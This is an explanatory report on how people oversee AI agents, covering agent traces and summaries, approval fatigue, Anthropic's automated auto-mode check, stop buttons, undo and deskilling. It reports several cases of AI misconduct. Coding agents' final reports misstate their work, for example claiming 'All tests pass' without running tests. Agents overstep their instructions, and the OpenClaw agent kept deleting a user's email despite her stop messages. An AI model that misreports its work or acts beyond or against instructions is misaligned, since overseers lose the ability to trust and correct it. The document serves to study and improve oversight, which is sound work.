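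The rise in confidence is worrying because people use their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the ordinary trace, participants' confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. An officer whose confidence followed this pattern and who rechecked only the doubtful rows would do little better than by picking rows at random. The result is tentative because the study had 12 participants, but a company can easily look for the same pattern by asking officers how sure they are during a test with seeded errors.

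Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks misled participants. The interface showed a check mark whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. They also note that participants could use the web freely and that many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

More recent results are more favourable to redesigned traces. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares a visual trace with the plain text display of the coding agent OpenCode, using ten records of real sessions. The results suggest that the visual version helped people understand what the agent had done, find errors and identify their causes, and do so faster. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a related test in which eight people looked up key facts in an agent's record. But people who are asked where the error is know that there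 is one, and the officer gets no such hint. A good visual trace may therefore be more useful for diagnosing a known fault than for noticing an unsuspected one.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants in the second study defended a wrong answer by saying the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar.

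An outline of the agent's process is much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. "Find the prices, then compare the totals" describes both a sound aquarium calculation and one with an invented youth price. Suppose the process looks reasonable for 95% of good rows and 85% of bad ones, and 2% of all rows are bad. The officer feels reassured by a reasonable-looking process, but it lowers the chance that a row is bad only from 2% to 1.8%.

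Supporting evidence can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see a source for each point, though several had not opened all the screenshots. In the third study, people often checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. A payments agent that added up an invoice correctly but took it from the wrong supplier would pass that kind of check.

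Hiding the agent's process would not solve this. The biologists in Passi and Singh's fieldwork caught the one-fly shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. The officer needs to see the particular step where the agent could have gone wrong, and an outline leaves that step out.

### Why full logs and short summaries both hide errors

A full log may contain the error, but the reader may never get to it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A log can also be wrong. In the pizza order, the participant read the agent's account of what it had done and believed that the cart held three items, but only the browser showed the cart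 itself.

A short summary is easy to read but leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. This measure is harsh because it counts at most one action per claim, so "filled in 392 amounts" would cover only one of them. Any useful summary also has to leave some things out.

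The more serious problem is that what remains in a report can be misleading. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files for text but never run a test. When an agent's actions diverged from its original plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. A summary may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent did when it improvised. This comparison of plans, actions and reports used broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that those reports gave false results.

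Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging any outcome an agent claims that no action in the log could have verified. If a payments agent reported "all bank details verified", the spreadsheet program could look for a step that compared the new numbers with an independent record, and flag the claim if there was none.

### A sign that would look different

Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". In a good example from their fieldwork, an agent had to classify moments in a video of a walking fly by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher began with a plot of two lines, one for each front leg. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The researcher can therefore check several steps by glancing at the plot, which is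 much faster than reading through them.

No single sign reveals every error. The researcher's plot would not reveal the one-frame shift in the labels, and the total at the bottom of the payments sheet would not reveal that amounts had been pasted one row too low. Comparing each supplier's payment with its usual range would reveal the misplaced amounts, because the electricity company would be listed as due the amount meant for the stationer. Designers should therefore start with the errors that matter and, for each one, find something that would look different if it had happened.

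Choosing informative signs takes knowledge of the work. The researcher knew how flies walk, and an officer knows which suppliers bill monthly. The laboratory team examined runs after they had finished, so the example is better evidence for choosing informative signs than for watching an agent live.

### What to put on the screen

The display below is an untested example of how the payments agent could present a finished batch. It starts with requirements and assumptions.

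| Requirement or assumption | Status | What a click opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each amount comes from this week's invoice | Not met in 3 rows, where the agent used last month's amount | The rows and last month's invoices |
| A second source confirms each new account number | Unknown in 1 row: the agent searched the supplier register and found nothing | The email, beside the old and new numbers |
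| No invoice appears twice | Met, according to the spreadsheet program | The list of invoice numbers |
| Assumption: part-deliveries are payable | Affects 2 rows | The orders and delivery notes |

One reason for this order is that the aquarium errors arose from assumptions that a reader of the plan would not have seen. Another is that the specification had the best results in the second study, though it did not catch more errors in the third. The display should therefore give exceptions the most space and show a requirement as met only when something other than the agent has checked it. Officers should also be able to add requirements, since some participants thought the researchers' lists were incomplete.

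Details should be one click away. Participants wanted to go straight from an overview to the evidence, and Passi and Singh recommend letting users click any part of a result to see the steps behind it. The click should open the invoice itself, because an agent that has misread an invoice will probably also describe it wrongly.

The agent should display the items with the most at stake most prominently. Suppose it rounds 60 foreign-currency amounts to the nearest penny, and also assumes that an email about an £18,000 payment is genuine. It would be better to sort these items by how much money the company could not recover if the agent were wrong than by number of rows, which would put the rounding first although it can cost at most 30 pence. Sorting by the agent's own confidence would be dangerous, since a fraudster's email may convince the agent. Passi and Singh add that the right amount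 of detail depends on the person as well as the task. An expert doing high-stakes work probably needs the detailed trace, while a novice may need alerts and simpler summaries.

The sheet should also distinguish the agent's edits from the officer's. Kumar and colleagues observed one developer who worked on a fix at the same time as the agent, which then duplicated part of the developer's work. Another was uneasy when the agent made edits because "I can't track exactly what and where". Developers' preference for diffs over explanations suggests that people will use a display of exact changes, though the study didn't test whether marking each author's edits helps people catch errors.

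The spreadsheet program should put its strongest mark on cells where the agent replaced an existing value, and keep the old value visible beside the new one. The mark should stay until the officer has opened the invoice. Colouring every cell the agent filled in would colour nearly the whole column, so no cell would stand out.

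## Asking for approval

A display helps only if the officer looks at it, so many agents also wait for someone to click to approve an action before they take it. In the payments sheet, this could mean 400 clicks a week or one, depending on which actions need approval.

| When the agent asks | In the payments sheet | What can get past the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before each action | Every match, amount and bank detail | An error the officer approves out of habit |
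| Before a class of actions | Every change to a supplier's bank details | An error in some other class, such as a wrong match |
| At the plan stage | Once on Monday, with a list of steps | An error the agent makes while following a sound plan |
| When a preference is unknown | When two orders fit the same invoice | An error the agent is sure about |
| Before an irreversible action | When the sheet is about to go to the bank | An error among 400 rows that the officer approves together |

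Horvitz's rule favours asking when probabilities are middling, on the assumption that the user thinks before answering. Products also differ in how much control they give the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Approval fatigue

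Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to permission requests as they pile up. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

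Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

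Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payments prompt that reads "Update cell F212?" also leaves out the effect of the change.

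### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they used it over 40% of the time.

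Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

As people get used to the agent, they may move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic prefers this interpretation to the alternative, that people stop overseeing the agent. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

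The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. If their turns also contain more actions, they could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of actions.

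The survey of developers points towards less oversight. Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave agents more freedom made up for it by looking harder at the remaining requests or using more safeguards. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and was not significantly related to safeguards in any of 110. But 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the behaviour Anthropic describes.

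Both readings are probably true of some users, and only counting the errors users catch could show which is more common. The monitoring reading is harder to apply to the finance officer. Anthropic notes that people can test software before release, and that the change may be slower where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. The officer can't run a similar test to catch an invoice for goods that never arrived.

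### People against an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscriptions, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. In this mode, a check by an AI model replaces the user's approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Riskier actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval.

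Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often 1,053 paid testers and an automated check stopped dangerous commands in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

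Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. These problems could explain some of the gap of 75 percentage points, but probably not all of it.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

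In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in its August post it still advises people to review such changes themselves.

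### A year of prompts

Suppose a team answers 50,000 approval prompts a year, about 200 each working day, and 1 in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. The rates from Anthropic's comparison give the following results for those 50 commands.

| Who reviews | Share missed | Missed out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 86.4% | 43.2 |
| The automated check alone | 11.0% | 5.5 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5% | 4.8 |
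| Both, according to Anthropic's counts | 10.4% | 5.2 |

The last row follows from two further figures: the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The two therefore had 137 catches and 110 misses in common. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people tended to miss the same commands as the check. At these rates, 50,000 human decisions a year would stop one extra dangerous command about every three and a half years.

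The result could be better or worse than this if what people catch depends on what the check catches. If people caught only commands that the check also caught, the pair would still miss 5.5. If people were good at exactly the cases the check gets wrong, they could catch all of those, because 13.6% is more than 11%. Reviewers help a company most when they judge what the check can't. For a payments agent, that might be whether a supplier really changed banks.

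The table leaves out false alarms. In Anthropic's test on its own staff's work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate it would block about 200 harmless commands a year along with 44 or 45 dangerous ones, so fewer than one block in five would be justified. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would mean more than 4,200 false alarms a year. A false alarm does little harm if the agent finds another route, but it does more if it interrupts somebody.

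People also refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. At 50,000 prompts a year, the other 3% would be 1,500 refusals, and at the testers' catch rate only about 7 of them would stop something dangerous. Many of the other refusals may still be sensible, since a user can refuse a safe command because they want a different approach. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive either, since nearly all the prompts are harmless.

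### Who decides when the check objects

The rows for both reviewers apply to systems where either one can stop a command. Many systems instead let the person overrule the check, which can remove most of its benefit.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

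| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules by class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The automated reviewer referred all the overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them. If the team in the worked example released 46% of the dangerous commands its check had blocked, 26 a year would get through instead of 5.5. This estimate is rough because some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, and the prompts described each action without giving a reason to refuse it.

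Rules by class did worst because participants mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Rules by class did significantly worse than approval of each action, but their difference from automated review was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the simulation, "never" would have stopped the agent from reading any private information without being asked to, and without impairing the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

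Asking people to approve each action worked much better here than in Anthropic's comparison, possibly because the day was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. People can evidently refuse actions when the prompts are few and easy to read, and when refusal is often warranted.

### The case against approving every step

Approving each step takes attention away from other work and, according to Anthropic's figures, catches few problems. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that legally requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

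*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used modelling, without human participants, to show that a system that asks more often can be less safe once reviewers tire. The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% during the next 150, for an average of 8%. If the agent asked only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these included 70% of the dangerous ones, the person would catch 17% of that 70%, or about 12% of the total. Asking about a tenth as many actions would stop about 50% more dangerous commands, although both catch rates are poor.

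The objection is that the person then stops following the work. The officer learns from a prompt what the agent is about to do, even when there is no reason to refuse. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that seeing only the final result made it hard to understand what the agent had done. When repeated blocks return control to a user who hasn't been following the work, that user has to judge a case that neither the agent nor the check could settle. Mitchell and colleagues criticise Anthropic's approach to oversight for overlooking the user's needs by relying on the user's input at the start and on the agent to come back with questions.

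The check also covers only actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A check that catches every dangerous command would still let a payments agent match an invoice to the wrong order.

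This argument strongly supports keeping people in contact with the work, but it gives little support to permission prompts, because an officer who clicks "yes" 400 times barely engages with any of the rows. A company that automates the check for danger should use the officer's freed-up attention for something the officer will read.

### Approving the plan

Plans look like a good thing to ask users to approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they don't approve them by reflex. This rate doesn't show that users can find the flaw in a plan that looks right, though, because they may reject a plan when they simply want something else done.

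*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's work makes their trust in it more accurate. The study gave 248 participants six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. For each task, an agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions as it worked, do both, or do neither. Three of the six initial plans contained faults.

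In every group, participants' trust was well placed about half the time, meaning that they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a faulty one. Trusting every initial plan would also have scored 50%, because half of the plans were sound. On the three tasks that began with a faulty plan, 3% to 27% of people judged it correctly, depending on the task and group. One participant wrote that the default plans "looked fine".

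Editing helped with one faulty plan and harmed some good ones. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions. Nobody got the right result without editing, and 10% to 13% did with it. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and its success rate was 89% to 95% when people left it alone and 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

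Users benefited more consistently from stepping in during execution. On a travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and being able to correct its actions raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. But involvement at either stage did not reliably improve results across the six tasks, and it made the work more demanding.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. A current agent would write better plans, but its remaining faults might be harder to spot. "Match the invoices, update bank details from this week's emails, mark the rows as ready" reads like a sensible plan, but taking bank details from emails is risky. Asking the officer to approve the plan is a good way to check whether the agent has understood the job, but a poor way to catch its errors.

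### Pausing at a real choice

An agent can ask the user only about things it can't know. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, built such an agent for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch what an agent does on a web page. They first gave four people an ordinary web agent for a week. It reported 484 tasks as complete, but in 182 of them the request had left a choice open and the agent had made it for the user. For example, when asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it picked one of several at the same price. Interviews about a sample of tasks showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such cases.

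At each step, Morae generates questions to check whether several options fit the request or a detail is missing. If so, it gathers enough information to explain the options, then pauses and presents them in a short form. In a test on 256 tasks, 60% of its pauses came at the right step, and it made 70% of the pauses it should have made.

Ten blind and low-vision people then compared Morae with other agents. With Morae they completed more tasks and made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with OpenAI's Operator, but they took longer (129 seconds compared with 87). A question such as "Which flavour?" may also be less prone to approval fatigue than "Allow this action?", because no single answer is nearly always right, though Peng and colleagues didn't test this over months of use.

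Morae can only ask about a choice it has detected. A payments agent built this way would pause if two purchase orders fit one invoice, but not if a fraudster's email clearly stated a new account number, because nothing in that request would look ambiguous.

Questions can also be timed to stop errors from spreading. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that schedules confirmation points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find, correct and redo faulty work. In a study with 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The payments agent could, for example, ask for confirmation of a supplier's matches before filling in the amounts that depend on them. However, a model that counts only time would schedule too few checks of bank details, because redoing the work would not recover money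 sent to a fraudster.

### Which questions to keep

In February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. The payments sheet involves one such action, sending it to the bank. Asking for approval only at that point would avoid fatigue, but the officer would have to approve all 400 rows at once, and at five to four on Thursday would have a strong incentive to click "yes".

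The officer should therefore answer a few questions earlier in the week, each about something the officer can judge better than the agent. If five suppliers change their bank details and six invoices fit more than one order, the officer answers eleven questions, as well as approving the release. Developers also want agents to check in at such moments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

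How the agent asks for approval matters as much as how often it asks. Having the officer type a new account number is safer than having them click "yes", provided they get it from a source other than the email, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. The rule against the agent writing in the bank's column should stay fixed, because an "ask" setting would leave the decision to a busy person.

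Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. For example, an officer who rejects an account number because the sender looks suspicious should be able to rule out that sender for every row.

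## Stopping the agent, taking over and keeping the skill to do so

Suppose the officer has approved a batch and the agent then starts copying account numbers from a suspicious email. To stop it, the officer has to look at the sheet, notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene, press stop, and wait for the agent to halt. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so a delay at any step lets more of its actions through.

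### How many actions get through

Suppose the agent takes one action every 2 seconds, and the officer, who is settling a dispute, glances at its work every 20 seconds. An error can happen at any point between two glances, so on average 10 seconds pass before the officer looks. If understanding, deciding and pressing stop take another 5 seconds, the agent completes about 7 more actions before it halts. At worst, the error comes just after a glance, and the agent completes about 12 more actions in the 25 seconds before it halts.

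These figures assume that the officer notices the error at the first glance and that the agent halts at once. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Further actions on average | At worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 7 | 12 |
| The officer reacts in 2.5 seconds | 6 | 11 |
| The officer glances every 10 seconds | 5 | 7 |
| The agent acts every 4 seconds | 3 | 6 |
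| The agent takes 10 seconds to halt | 12 | 17 |
| The officer notices the error at only half of glances | 17 | No limit |

Faster reactions help least, because most of the delay comes before the officer has seen anything. Looking at the work but missing the error adds the most delay. If the officer looks only every half hour, the agent takes about 450 actions on average before the officer can stop it, enough to finish the sheet. A stop button is then nearly useless, and the officer depends on being able to reverse the work.

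The further actions may also build on the error. If the agent has misread which column holds the amounts, all 7 actions will be wrong in the same way. Passi and Singh add that agents often change their plans as they work, so a person still interpreting one step may already have an outdated understanding of the plan.

### What driving research adds

The most extensive measurements of how quickly people take over come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which a car drove itself until a warning or a hazard required the driver to act. Takeover time is the time from that moment until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

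| Comparison within studies | Average difference in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Having a longer time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Receiving a warning, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |

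The figures for sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each. It is also uncertain how much warnings help. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that they cut takeover time by 64.7%, whereas a cut of 0.58 seconds is only about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time. Still, if the spreadsheet program detects a changed account number, it should probably make a sound as well as colour the cell, particularly for an officer who is holding a phone.

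People took over about a second faster on their second attempt, so practice is an easy way to save time. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing drivers and giving them enough time rather than designing new kinds of warning. They also caution that a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Drivers with more time often used it to check their mirrors, while some who had to hurry braked or steered dangerously hard. The average takeover times also leave out drivers who never responded.

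The driving studies are a poor guide to desktop work because most of them gave drivers a warning and the rest presented a hazard on the road. A payments agent that has accepted a forged email has detected no problem to warn the officer about, and a wrong account number is harder to notice than a road hazard. The 2.72 seconds measured in the driving studies therefore leaves out the time the officer needs to notice the error, which is the longest part of the delay.

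A driver who brakes has also begun to deal with the hazard, but an officer who stops the agent may still have to work out which rows it left half finished. Five seconds is a reasonable time to allow for stopping the agent, but far too short for taking over its job.

The last difference helps the officer, because a spreadsheet can be left alone while someone works out what happened, whereas a moving car always needs a driver. The officer can therefore stop the agent on suspicion and investigate afterwards, provided resuming is easy and a false alarm does little harm.

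### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

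The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Yue's account and described her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier conversation to fit its model's text limit. The condensed version left out her instruction.

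At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. At the rate in the payments example, an agent would complete 90 actions in those three minutes.

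By 6:01 Yue had looked, noticed the problem, decided to intervene and acted, but the last step failed because the agent did not halt, probably because it did not recognise her messages as commands to stop. The OpenClaw code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the documented stop commands had been single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". Yue had used whole phrases. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, an ordinary message does not interrupt a command that is already running.

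According to OpenClaw's (2026) release notes, a test version from the same week adds "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, with or without exclamation marks. The notes don't list "Stop don't do anything". A longer list helps, but a user in a panic shouldn't have to guess the right wording.

Yue's control over the agent had failed earlier, when compaction removed the rule against acting without her approval. A rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost this way. If the mail program had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the rule would have done no harm.

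### A stop that works from anywhere

The officer should be able to stop the payments agent from a phone as well as from the sheet, with one button that always does the same thing. The command should go to the program that carries out the agent's actions, not to the model, which might misinterpret it or process it too late. That program should block any new action, cancel those in the queue, and show on the screen that the agent has halted. As a backup, the officer should be able to withdraw the agent's access to the sheet and the mailbox from another device, even if the agent's program has frozen.

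The spreadsheet program can apply either all of the agent's changes to a row or none of them, so that it leaves no row half finished. For longer operations, it should list what the agent had finished, what it had started but not finished, and what it had not begun.

### Holding actions and slowing down

A stop works better if the agent's actions don't take effect immediately. For example, email programs with an "undo send" button wait a few seconds before sending a message, and pressing the button during that time cancels it.

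In the original example, the officer stops the agent between 5 and 25 seconds after an error. Holding each change for 15 seconds would let the officer cancel about half of the errors before they took effect, and holding it for 25 seconds would let them cancel all the errors they noticed at the first glance. The agent can keep working during the hold if it can see its pending changes. If it had to wait 25 seconds before starting each new row, 400 rows would take 2 hours and 47 minutes.

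A short hold, like any time-limited veto, helps only if someone is watching. A hold on a change of bank details should last until the officer has reviewed the change.

The agent's speed should also depend on what it is doing. It can fill in an amount every 2 seconds, because the officer can correct the amounts later. If it emailed suppliers at that rate, in the worst case about 12 emails could go out before the officer stopped it. With a limit of one a minute, at most one would. A total limit is useful too, because a slow agent can still do a lot of damage over a weekend. Passi and Singh's list of limits that users can set before an agent starts includes budgets for how many times it may use its tools.

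### Checkpoints, and what undo cannot reach

A checkpoint is a saved state the user can return to. The payments agent could create one before each batch and record every change it makes, so that the officer could reverse one row or the whole batch. Undo also has to account for anything that depended on the reversed change. If the officer reverses a wrong match, the program should flag the amount and the "ready to pay" mark that relied on it.

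Restoring a checkpoint undoes changes only in the data it covers. If the agent puts a wrong account number in the supplier register and the officer restores only the sheet, the error will return the next time the sheet pulls data from the register.

| What the agent did | What undo can restore | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrote an amount | The old amount | Nothing, if the sheet hasn't gone to the bank |
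| Changed the supplier register | The old entry | Copies of the new entry in other files |
| Emailed a supplier | Nothing once the email has gone | The supplier's knowledge, and anything they do because of it |
| Sent the sheet to the bank | The sheet | The payments |

Once the agent has sent a message or a payment, the officer can only try to make up for it by sending a correction or asking the bank to recall the money, and both depend on somebody else's cooperation. For each action the agent can take, designers should therefore find the point after which it can't be undone and put a delay or a check just before it.

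### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Once the agent has stopped, someone has to finish the sheet. Bainbridge, and later Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argued that supervising automation weakens the skill needed to do this. Newer studies of doctors and programmers provide some evidence for that, but they measure different things, since the doctors already had the skill and the programmers were trying to learn it.

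*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used AI did worse without it. Four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Examinations were then done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

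Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have had less time for each examination, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

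The results with AI switched on strengthen this objection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, no better than before AI was introduced, although earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Loss of skill could explain the low figure only if it also affected the doctors' work with AI, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower detection with and without AI.

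Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made them less motivated and less focused when working without it. An officer with that problem needs help with attention, and there is already some evidence that short spells of manual work help, whereas an officer who can no longer tell a forged invoice from a real one needs training.

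### Learning a skill with AI at hand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing different periods. It studied 52 software engineers, most of them junior, as they learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. All had used Python weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio. Half could use an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which published the research, the engineers did a warm-up, wrote two features with Trio and then took a quiz.

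The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations), according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. News reports usually give the gap as 17%. The group with AI finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Scores differed most on debugging, the skill most relevant to catching an agent's errors.

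Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected to treating the experiment as proof that AI makes users slower and dumber. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who used AI for a short task learned less about the tool they were using. It doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a few more weeks of work, or whether an expert would forget something already learned. The warning applies most clearly to a new officer who has never prepared a payments sheet without the agent.

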